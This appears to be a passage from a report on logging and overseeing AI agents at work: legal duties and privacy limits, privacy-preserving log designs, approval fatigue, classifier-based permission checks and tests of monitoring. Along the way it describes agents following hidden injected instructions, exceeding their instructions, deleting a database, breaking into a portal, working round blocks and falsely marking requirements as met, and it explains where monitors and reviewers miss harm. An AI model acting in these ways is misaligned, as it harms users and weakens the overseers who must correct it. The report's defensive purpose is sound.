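Logs can also leave a company lawfully. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations as possible evidence, including those users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and companies that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. Companies with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

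OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the publishers. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it already held, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company also had to keep saving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

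A second dispute concerned older logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to run the search itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did.

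The court ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and a second judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains why. Even conversations unrelated to the articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. The court considered that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the material sufficiently protected users' privacy. It also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps because users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily.

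These 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They were available because OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, months before any court told it to stop deleting them. A court can likewise order a company to hand over agent logs it keeps for security, even if the company has promised to use them for nothing else.

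Deletion has legal risks too. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. A fixed deletion schedule that a company set before any dispute is easier to defend than a sudden clear-out, but the company has to suspend it for relevant records once a lawsuit is likely. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November.

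### Duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles divide up the work:

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
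| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system at work | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

An agent that answers customers' emails would probably not be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas covered. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in these areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

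Article 12 of the Act requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but not a full transcript. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A company using another kind of high-risk system therefore has some choice about how much text to record. It should decide early, because the six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to everything the system logs automatically.

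According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum for keeping records applies unless EU or national law, "in particular" the law on personal data, provides otherwise. The article also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Default settings can keep records for slightly less than the six-month minimum for high-risk systems. For example, Microsoft keeps its audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days by default, but six months is always at least 181 days. A company relying on those records for a high-risk system would need to copy them elsewhere or extend the retention period.

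### Limits on keeping and reading them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agent logs, whether or not the agent is high-risk. A company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose, and a possible future need does not count as one. It must collect no more than the purpose requires and delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. A company that collected logs to investigate leaks cannot simply start using them to rank sales staff by how often they ask for help. Customers and employees can also ask for a copy of the data about them, which is hard to provide if it is spread over millions of log entries.

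The GDPR also gives a company reasons to keep good records. The company has to secure personal data, and after a breach that puts people at risk, it normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator and say, where it can, roughly how many people are affected. Without a usable log, the company in the customer-email case might have to warn all of its customers instead of 40. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

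The United Kingdom has similar rules. Under guidance published in October 2023 by its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, employers should tell workers what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and assess the effects in advance if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the regulator warned against defining an agent's purpose so broadly that it could justify processing almost any personal data. It also said that the organisation, not the agent, is responsible for complying with the law.

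A case from before AI agents shows how privacy law limits monitoring at work. In 2007, a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer who had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at its request to answer customers. The company had recorded his messages for about a week to prove that he was using the account privately, against its rules. The resulting 45-page transcript included intimate messages to his fiancée. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The ban on private use therefore did not by itself justify reading everything. The court also treated monitoring the flow of messages as less intrusive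 than reading them, which supports keeping metadata (who, when and which tool) separate from text.

In some countries, employees have a say through an elected works council. In Germany, the council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an agent that logs each employee's requests is almost certainly covered.

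In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on a dispute at a company that let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The works council wanted this stopped until it and the company had agreed on terms. The court refused, partly because the company could not see what employees typed into those accounts. That reason would not have applied if the company had provided the accounts and kept the logs. A German company that plans to log its agents should therefore negotiate with its works council before it starts logging.

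### How monitoring affects employees

The warning email that reduced snooping at the hospital targeted only people who had broken a clear rule. The evidence for general monitoring is weaker. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. They found that monitoring increased stress, and they found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes to monitoring when their employer was open about it and used less invasive methods.

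Monitoring may encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In an experiment for *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues told some workers that they were under surveillance, then gave everybody a chance to cheat. The monitored workers cheated more, though the effect was weaker among those who thought their treatment was fair. The researchers think people feel less responsible for their conduct when they are watched. This doesn't contradict the hospital result, because the hospital's staff learned that a specific act was wrong and that somebody had noticed it, while the workers in the experiment learned only that they were being watched.

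Some people will avoid a monitored job or tool. In a 2023 survey for the UK regulator, 70% of respondents said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, and only 19% would be comfortable taking a new job where they knew they would be monitored. The survey did not cover AI agents, but it seems likely that some employees would move their questions to a personal account if logging were heavy. The company would then have no record of those questions, and its data would sit in a consumer chatbot, the kind whose logs a court ordered OpenAI to hand over.

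### The case for each kind of record

Security staff want full records because they can't predict what they will need to know. They may not recognise a new kind of attack until months later, when nobody can add the missing text to the log. Full records can also protect employees. If agent A-117 sends an email that employee 2093 wanted only as a draft, the wording of the instruction may be the only proof of what the employee asked for.

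People whose data appears in the records have good reasons to want the company to store less of it. At the example company, which has 10 harmful runs among 10,000 a day, a full record keeps 999 harmless runs for every harmful one. The customers whose data passes through those runs probably don't know that the log exists. Not storing their data protects them more reliably than restricting who may read it, because a new manager can change the restrictions, and a burglar or a court can obtain the log despite them.

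Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the record. Most of the privacy risk comes from the text, and most routine checks need only the metadata, so the remedies below are meant to prevent people from reading the text until they have a specific reason to.

### Metadata only

Microsoft uses this approach for its audit log. According to Microsoft, an entry for a conversation with an agent built in Copilot Studio contains the date and time, the organisation, the user, the resources involved and a transcript number, but not the text. The text is in a separate store, and a customer can set its retention period to zero days. The published list of fields supports this description, although another Microsoft page states that prompts and responses are "captured" in the audit log. For each message, the list has an identifier and fields for whether a person wrote it and whether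 it looked like an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules.

Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons for this design: administrators should not be able to read everyone's prompts in a general log, and neither should an intruder who steals an administrator's account. Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, then shows how people with special privileges can retrieve the prompts through Microsoft's legal search tool and load them into its software. This is useful in an investigation, but doing it routinely would create another searchable copy of text that Microsoft had kept separate.

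Metadata can be sensitive too. Microsoft's entries include the names of the files that Copilot opened, and a name like "Redundancy list, March" can reveal that a company is planning redundancies. The times of the entries also show who works late.

Leaving text out of the records affects some detection methods more than others. Limits on the number of emails or records still work, as do comparisons with an agent's normal behaviour. A language model that checks whether an action fits the request needs the text, but the company can run this check while the agent works and store only the result. The company then cannot verify that result later, or search old runs for an attack that nobody recognised at the time.

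### Redaction and pseudonyms

Redaction at capture removes sensitive text before it reaches the log. Passwords are the easiest to redact, since an investigator almost never needs the password itself. The recorder should replace it with a label such as "payroll database password", so the company can tell which password to change.

Personal details are harder to find. Even the best combination of scanners in El Yagoubi and colleagues' test missed about 7% of leaks. If 100,000 of the example company's 400,000 daily events contained personal details, a redactor with that miss rate would leave about 7,000 a day in the log. A stricter redactor would miss fewer but remove more harmless text, some of which might be evidence. For example, if it deleted a rival's contact details from a customer's message, the investigator could no longer match the hidden instruction to the agent's query. Replacing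 each name with a consistent label, such as "customer 17", preserves the match.

Redacting records later is slow. OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to remove identifying details from 20 million chats. Removing names may also not be enough, because a customer who mentions an unusual illness and a small home town may still be recognisable.

Pseudonyms replace each person's identity in the records with a code, and the company stores the list matching codes to people separately. This makes misuse only slightly harder to detect as long as each person's code stays the same, because a program can still detect that one person has made five forbidden requests since a warning. If the codes change every month, the program will miss anyone who spreads the requests over several months. The codes also have to be random or depend on a secret key. If the company hashed its four-digit employee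 numbers without a key, anyone could hash all 10,000 possible numbers and find the match. Under the GDPR, pseudonymous logs are still personal data for a company that can identify the people in them.

### Encrypted content and two-person access

Encryption keeps all the text but makes it unreadable without a key. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, leaves the tool's name and the time readable and can encrypt the rest. Each batch of events has a key derived from a master secret, and each event has its own key derived from the batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. The auditor can also check the decrypted text against the hash in the log to confirm that nobody has altered it.

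This protects the other 997 events only if the company keeps control of the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can open the whole batch. Deleting a single event's key does not erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can generate the deleted key again. To erase an event, the company has to delete the encrypted text. It can keep the hash, so the chain of hashes remains intact and still proves that an entry existed. The encrypted text must therefore be in a store that allows deletion, even if the log does not.

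This kind of encryption might have limited an exposure like McKinsey's, but only for copies kept for investigators. A chat tool has to show employees their own past conversations, so it needs access to readable text.

A company can also require two people to approve each opening of the text, such as one from security and one from the works council or the privacy team. This makes casual snooping much harder, and the approvals should also be logged. The main drawback is the time it takes. The example company still had about 65 alarms a day after a second automatic check. If two people spent ten minutes on each, they would use almost 22 hours of staff time a day, or nearly three full-time jobs. It makes sense to let a program resolve what it can from metadata and to reserve the two-person rule for text that identifies someone. The company also needs an emergency procedure for attacks that start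 when a second approver may be unavailable, such as on a Saturday night. One person could open the text at once, and the second could review the decision on Monday.

### Short retention for text

Metadata and text don't need the same retention period. If the example company keeps text for 30 days instead of a year, a thief would find text from about 300,000 runs instead of 3.65 million, and the text would take up 360 GB instead of 4.4 TB.

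A company has to keep the text of its agents' runs long enough for somebody to notice any harm. OpenAI may have taken as long as 55 days to discover its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. Under a 30-day limit, the text of that run could have been deleted before the review reached it, but 90 days would have been enough. A company can also keep the few runs longer if a monitor has flagged them and delete the rest sooner, but the rest would include any harmful runs that the monitor missed.

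Brömme also proposes selecting records by risk. Calls to external tools, approvals, permission changes and data transfers would get individual proofs, while routine messages between agents would stay in local storage. Brömme has not tested the design, but it fits the legal principle that a company should collect no more data than it needs for its purpose.

### Aggregate analysis

Some questions about groups of runs can be answered without anyone reading an individual run. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system for doing this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few users, and uses a model to describe each remaining group. Another model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

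Anthropic used Clio to study a million conversations with its chatbot. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance. Clio also helped uncover a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a monitor that judged them one at a time would have missed the network.

An employer could use the same aggregate analysis to learn that many sales staff ask agents for data they are not allowed to see, and then correct the permissions or the training. It would not find the one employee who is stealing the customer list, because the system discards groups of one. In a team of six, even a group can be too small to hide anyone's identity. The analysis also needs access to the text at the start, so a company that relies on it should delete the text soon after the summaries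 are ready.

### What remains of the customer email

Suppose the email about one customer contained the details of 40 others, and the company has only its own agent log to investigate with.

| What the company keeps | Who asked for it and who approved it? | How many records did the agent read? | Whose details went out? | Did a hidden instruction cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
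| Metadata only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text with customers' details removed | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Pseudonyms for staff and customers | After a look-up | Yes | After a look-up | Usually |
| Encrypted text, opened by two people | Yes | Yes | After approval | Usually, after approval |
| Text for 90 days, metadata for a year | Yes | Yes | For 90 days | Usually, for 90 days |
| Aggregates only | No | No | No | No |

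Metadata alone would show that the agent drew on 41 records for an email about one customer, which is a warning sign. It would not show whether the final draft still contained them all, so the company might have to warn 40 people about a leak that affected three. Adding a field for the identifiers of the customers whose records the agent attached would help narrow down who was affected, without storing any of their details.

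The agent's log can refer to the sent message by its number on the mail server instead of keeping another copy, if the server keeps mail for as long as investigators might need it. But the server has no copy of the draft that the check blocked, or of the customer's message if the agent received it through a web form, so those texts are worth encrypting and keeping in the log.

For an agent like A-117, a company could reasonably remove passwords when it records the text, keep the remaining text encrypted for 90 days and keep the metadata for a year. If the recipient complains after four months, the company can still identify the employee who approved the email and see how many records the agent used for it. It can no longer read the instruction, so it should be cautious about blaming anyone.

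## Keeping monitored agents usable

Monitoring takes time and attention from the people who work with agents, and if it takes too much, they can end up checking less. An employee who has to approve every step soon approves without looking, and a reviewer given a 40-step trace skims it. Developers switch off a check that keeps them waiting, and a manager who gets a large bill for audits orders fewer.

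### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they often disagree with it when they stop to read a proposal.

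To test whether people still read approval requests, Anthropic arranged a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own projects might do better.

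A similar change can occur over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. Habit and time pressure may add to the effect of trust. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

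Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting helps when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to interrupt it.

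### Alternatives to constant prompting

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The agent works freely inside it and asks permission only when it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Sandboxing suits coding, where most of the work stays in one folder. It would do much less for agent A-117, whose job is to write to customers outside the company.

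Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions by risk instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may always read and search files. It may also edit files within the project, because the developer can review and reverse those changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade the classifier to allow something harmful.

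The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic has published several miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
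| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

The 17% figure is the best guide to ordinary work, although it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Clearer instructions should help, since *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that such checks work better when the scope of the user's permission is explicit.

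In the test with 1,053 people, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

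An independent study was less favourable to automatic screening. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The first group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

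| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since 84% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But the result shows that identifying a risky action is not enough if the person who then decides on it usually agrees. Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem by blocking the action itself.

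Writing rules in advance didn't help much because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

### Finding a mistake in an agent's work

People who take the time to check an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete a series of tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such mistakes. When they failed and rated their confidence that the code was correct, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

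In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory tests, but many reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. For example, the code for one billing task ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

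A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious mistake, but in only one of 11 cases when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

A better display of the agent's steps does not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that looks up information on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to compare the price of a family's annual aquarium passes with that of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had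 estimated a child's price it could not find. Only half of the participants affected by this noticed it.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants' explanations are more informative. Several said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

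For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements with links to the full trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in the wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The trace diagrams described under "Stopping errors early and undoing them" had a clearer benefit, but they were tested with multiple-choice questions, and answering those is easier than noticing an unexpected mistake.

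*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows a hidden instruction to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

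| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped here, but decisions took more than twice as long and participants found the work harder. Stating the consequence seemed to help further without adding any facts, although in a study of this size the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a connection across several steps, participants still approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays.

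### What to show first

Together these studies suggest putting the possible problem first and the story of how the agent worked second. For the customer email, the prompt might look like this:

```
You asked for     "Email customer 1 her new delivery date"
About to happen   Send an email and one attachment outside the company
Effect            Customer 1 receives the records of 41 customers
Mismatch          Request: 1 customer. Attachment: 41 customers.
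Can be undone     No
Look further      Database query | Attachment | Full trace
```

The first line repeats the employee's request word for word, because an employee who returns after an hour may not remember it exactly. The descriptions of the action and its effect need to come from the recorder, not from the agent's account.

The display should show mismatches prominently because they are common and agents often ignore them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A program can check for these conflicts and show them to the reviewer. The display should also list what the agent assumed or could not find, such as the child's price at the aquarium. The line about undoing the action helps the employee judge how much care the decision needs, and *Let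 the Agent Do It?* recommends that suppliers include it.

The full trace, the agent's reasoning and the complete tool results can stay behind links. Reviewers still need access to them, because participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the list of requirements hard to follow without the steps behind it. A row of green ticks is best left out, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks in their display contributed to participants' confidence in wrong answers. The agent had sometimes marked a requirement as met when it was not.

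### How checks add up over a long run

A delay too short to notice on one tool call can become a nuisance across a hundred. A rule-based check like the one in Aegis adds less than a second in total over those hundred calls. If a language model instead spends five seconds reasoning about each call, the run takes over eight minutes longer. If a quick check takes half a second per call and sends 8.5% on for full reasoning, the added time falls to about a minute and a half. Waiting for an employee in a meeting to answer a single question can add an hour.

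Wrong blocks also accumulate. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 harmless calls is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. At 8.5%, almost every run would have one. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a block: the classifier returns a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code involves the user. This limit matters because an agent looking for another way to finish its task may find a way round the rule.

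The cost of auditing depends mostly on how much text the auditor reads. For example, if each step of a 40-step run adds 1,000 tokens and the agent's model rereads everything so far at each step, the model will have read 820,000 tokens by the end.

| What the auditor reads | Tokens | Compared with the agent's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run so far, at every step | 820,000 | 100% |
| The last five steps, at every step | 190,000 | 23% |
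| The whole run so far, at steps 10, 20 and 30 | 60,000 | 7% |

The first option roughly doubles the input cost if both models have the same price. A cheaper auditor, or a discount for text that a model has already processed, would reduce the extra cost. Reading only the last five steps avoids most of it, but the auditor could miss a hidden instruction that the agent read at step 2. Auditing a few risky calls with the whole run available is cheaper still and keeps that evidence, if the calls are chosen reliably. In Claude Code, the extra cost has been low enough that Anthropic stopped charging most users for it in August.

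### Asking only about the riskiest actions

The largest burden of monitoring agents is often the time employees spend answering prompts. If 200 people each answer 25 prompts a day and spend 12 seconds on each, they spend a total of 16.7 hours a day. If the company asks only about the riskiest 4%, the number of prompts falls from 5,000 a day to 200, or about one per person. Even if people then spend a full minute on each prompt, five times as long as before, the total is only 3.3 hours a day.

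This is cheaper, but it is safer only under certain conditions. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the ranking puts in the riskiest 4%, and r the share of those that people refuse. The prompts then stop s × r of all harmful actions. If people refuse a share r₀ when they have to answer every prompt, asking less often is safer only if:

s × r > r₀

For example, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests with the short description and about 76% with the best display.

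| What people have to review | Harmful actions they review | Share they refuse | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with a short description | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Riskiest 4%, good ranking | 90% | 76% | 68% |
| Riskiest 4%, mediocre ranking | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| A random 4% | 4% | 76% | 3% |

At these rates, the ranking has to put at least 59% of harmful actions in the top 4%. If people refused only 13.6% under constant prompting, as in Anthropic's test, 18% would be enough. The volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than an office worker would, so a company should measure its own rates.

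To block more unrequested actions with fewer prompts, people also have to review each prompt more carefully. If r stays the same as r₀, even a perfect ranking can only match constant prompting. In Yan's study, participants who received ten prompts blocked no more unrequested actions than those who received 18. A company can't assume that fewer prompts will lead to better decisions, and should also improve the prompts' content.

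As with alarms, the ranking also has to account for possible damage, using facts the agent can't reword, such as the recipient, the amount, the number of records and whether anyone can undo the action. Irreversible actions are a good place to start. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its public interface were irreversible, so asking a person about each one would mean about one question per 125 calls. The remaining actions still need automatic blocks, spending limits and backups, because no person will review them in advance.

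### The workload of alarms

Reviewing alarms tires security staff too. The example company's tuned filter produced about 596 alarms a day, which would take almost 50 hours to review at five minutes each. The second automatic check reduced them to about 65, which would take less than five and a half hours.

One person could handle 65 alarms in a day but might be paying little attention by the end. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem. A dangerous action can get through because the automatic check allows it, or because the check refers it to a reviewer who is too busy or tired to notice the danger. If the check refers more actions, it wrongly allows fewer dangerous ones, but reviewers can miss more, so past some point a more cautious check lets more harm through.

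Dividing the 65 alarms among three people would give each about 22. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the work they approve. A sales manager with a monthly target, for example, is a poor choice to review the sales team's agents. Yu and colleagues recommend rechecking long, unbroken series of approvals by the same person.

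### When people avoid the checks

People who find the checks too troublesome can switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, a factor was that the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, it might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do.

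Anthropic's usage data suggests this is common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Almost half of command-line users have written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. Anthropic is promoting its own replacement for prompts, but the figures come from records of what users did, not from a survey.

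These users at least stayed in a tool that their employer may be able to monitor. Others may move their work to personal accounts because they dislike surveillance, or because the approved agent is slow or keeps refusing ordinary work. The supplier's figures don't measure this shift, and the company's own dashboard may even appear to improve, because fewer runs set off fewer alarms.

A stricter check can detect fewer harmful runs overall if it drives work to unmonitored tools. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, auditing every action detected 81.5% of harmful runs, compared with 72.8% for the tuned filter. Suppose full auditing drives a share u of the work to unmonitored tools, the filter drives none away, and harmful runs are spread evenly across the work. Full auditing then detects 81.5% × (1 − u) of harmful runs, which is less than the filter detects once u exceeds about 11%.

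A company can look for this shift by tracking each team's use of its approved agents. If a team's runs fall by half in the week after a new check starts but it produces as much work as before, someone should ask the team how it is doing the work. Network logs and expense claims may help show whether it is using another tool, as they did with the inventory. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if the company treats the answer as a report of a fault in the approved agent. Blocking the other tool without fixing that agent may only move the work to a personal phone.

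## Testing whether the monitoring works

A company's policy may require it to log every agent run, but the policy shows only what the company intended. Anyone judging the monitoring needs to know whether the log contains the run that went wrong. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) similarly argues that having a logging standard does not prove that the company captured the relevant run.

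Software can lose log entries even when everyone follows the policy. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used open-source coding agent, as released and separately recorded its exchanges with the model. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent's log was missing tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent rejects some replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log still looks like the record of a complete and orderly run.

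A crash can also erase log entries. Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and logs each decision in a hash chain. With a faster database setting, which confirms an entry before saving it to disk, crashes erased seven decisions the service had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest. With the safer setting, across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, the log kept every decision the service returned.

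The claim "every action is logged" is too vague to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends specifying four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that will be used to test it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. One clear exception then disproves the claim, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any exception.

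In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the hour in question, so the verdict is "undecidable".

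### Five questions to ask about a run

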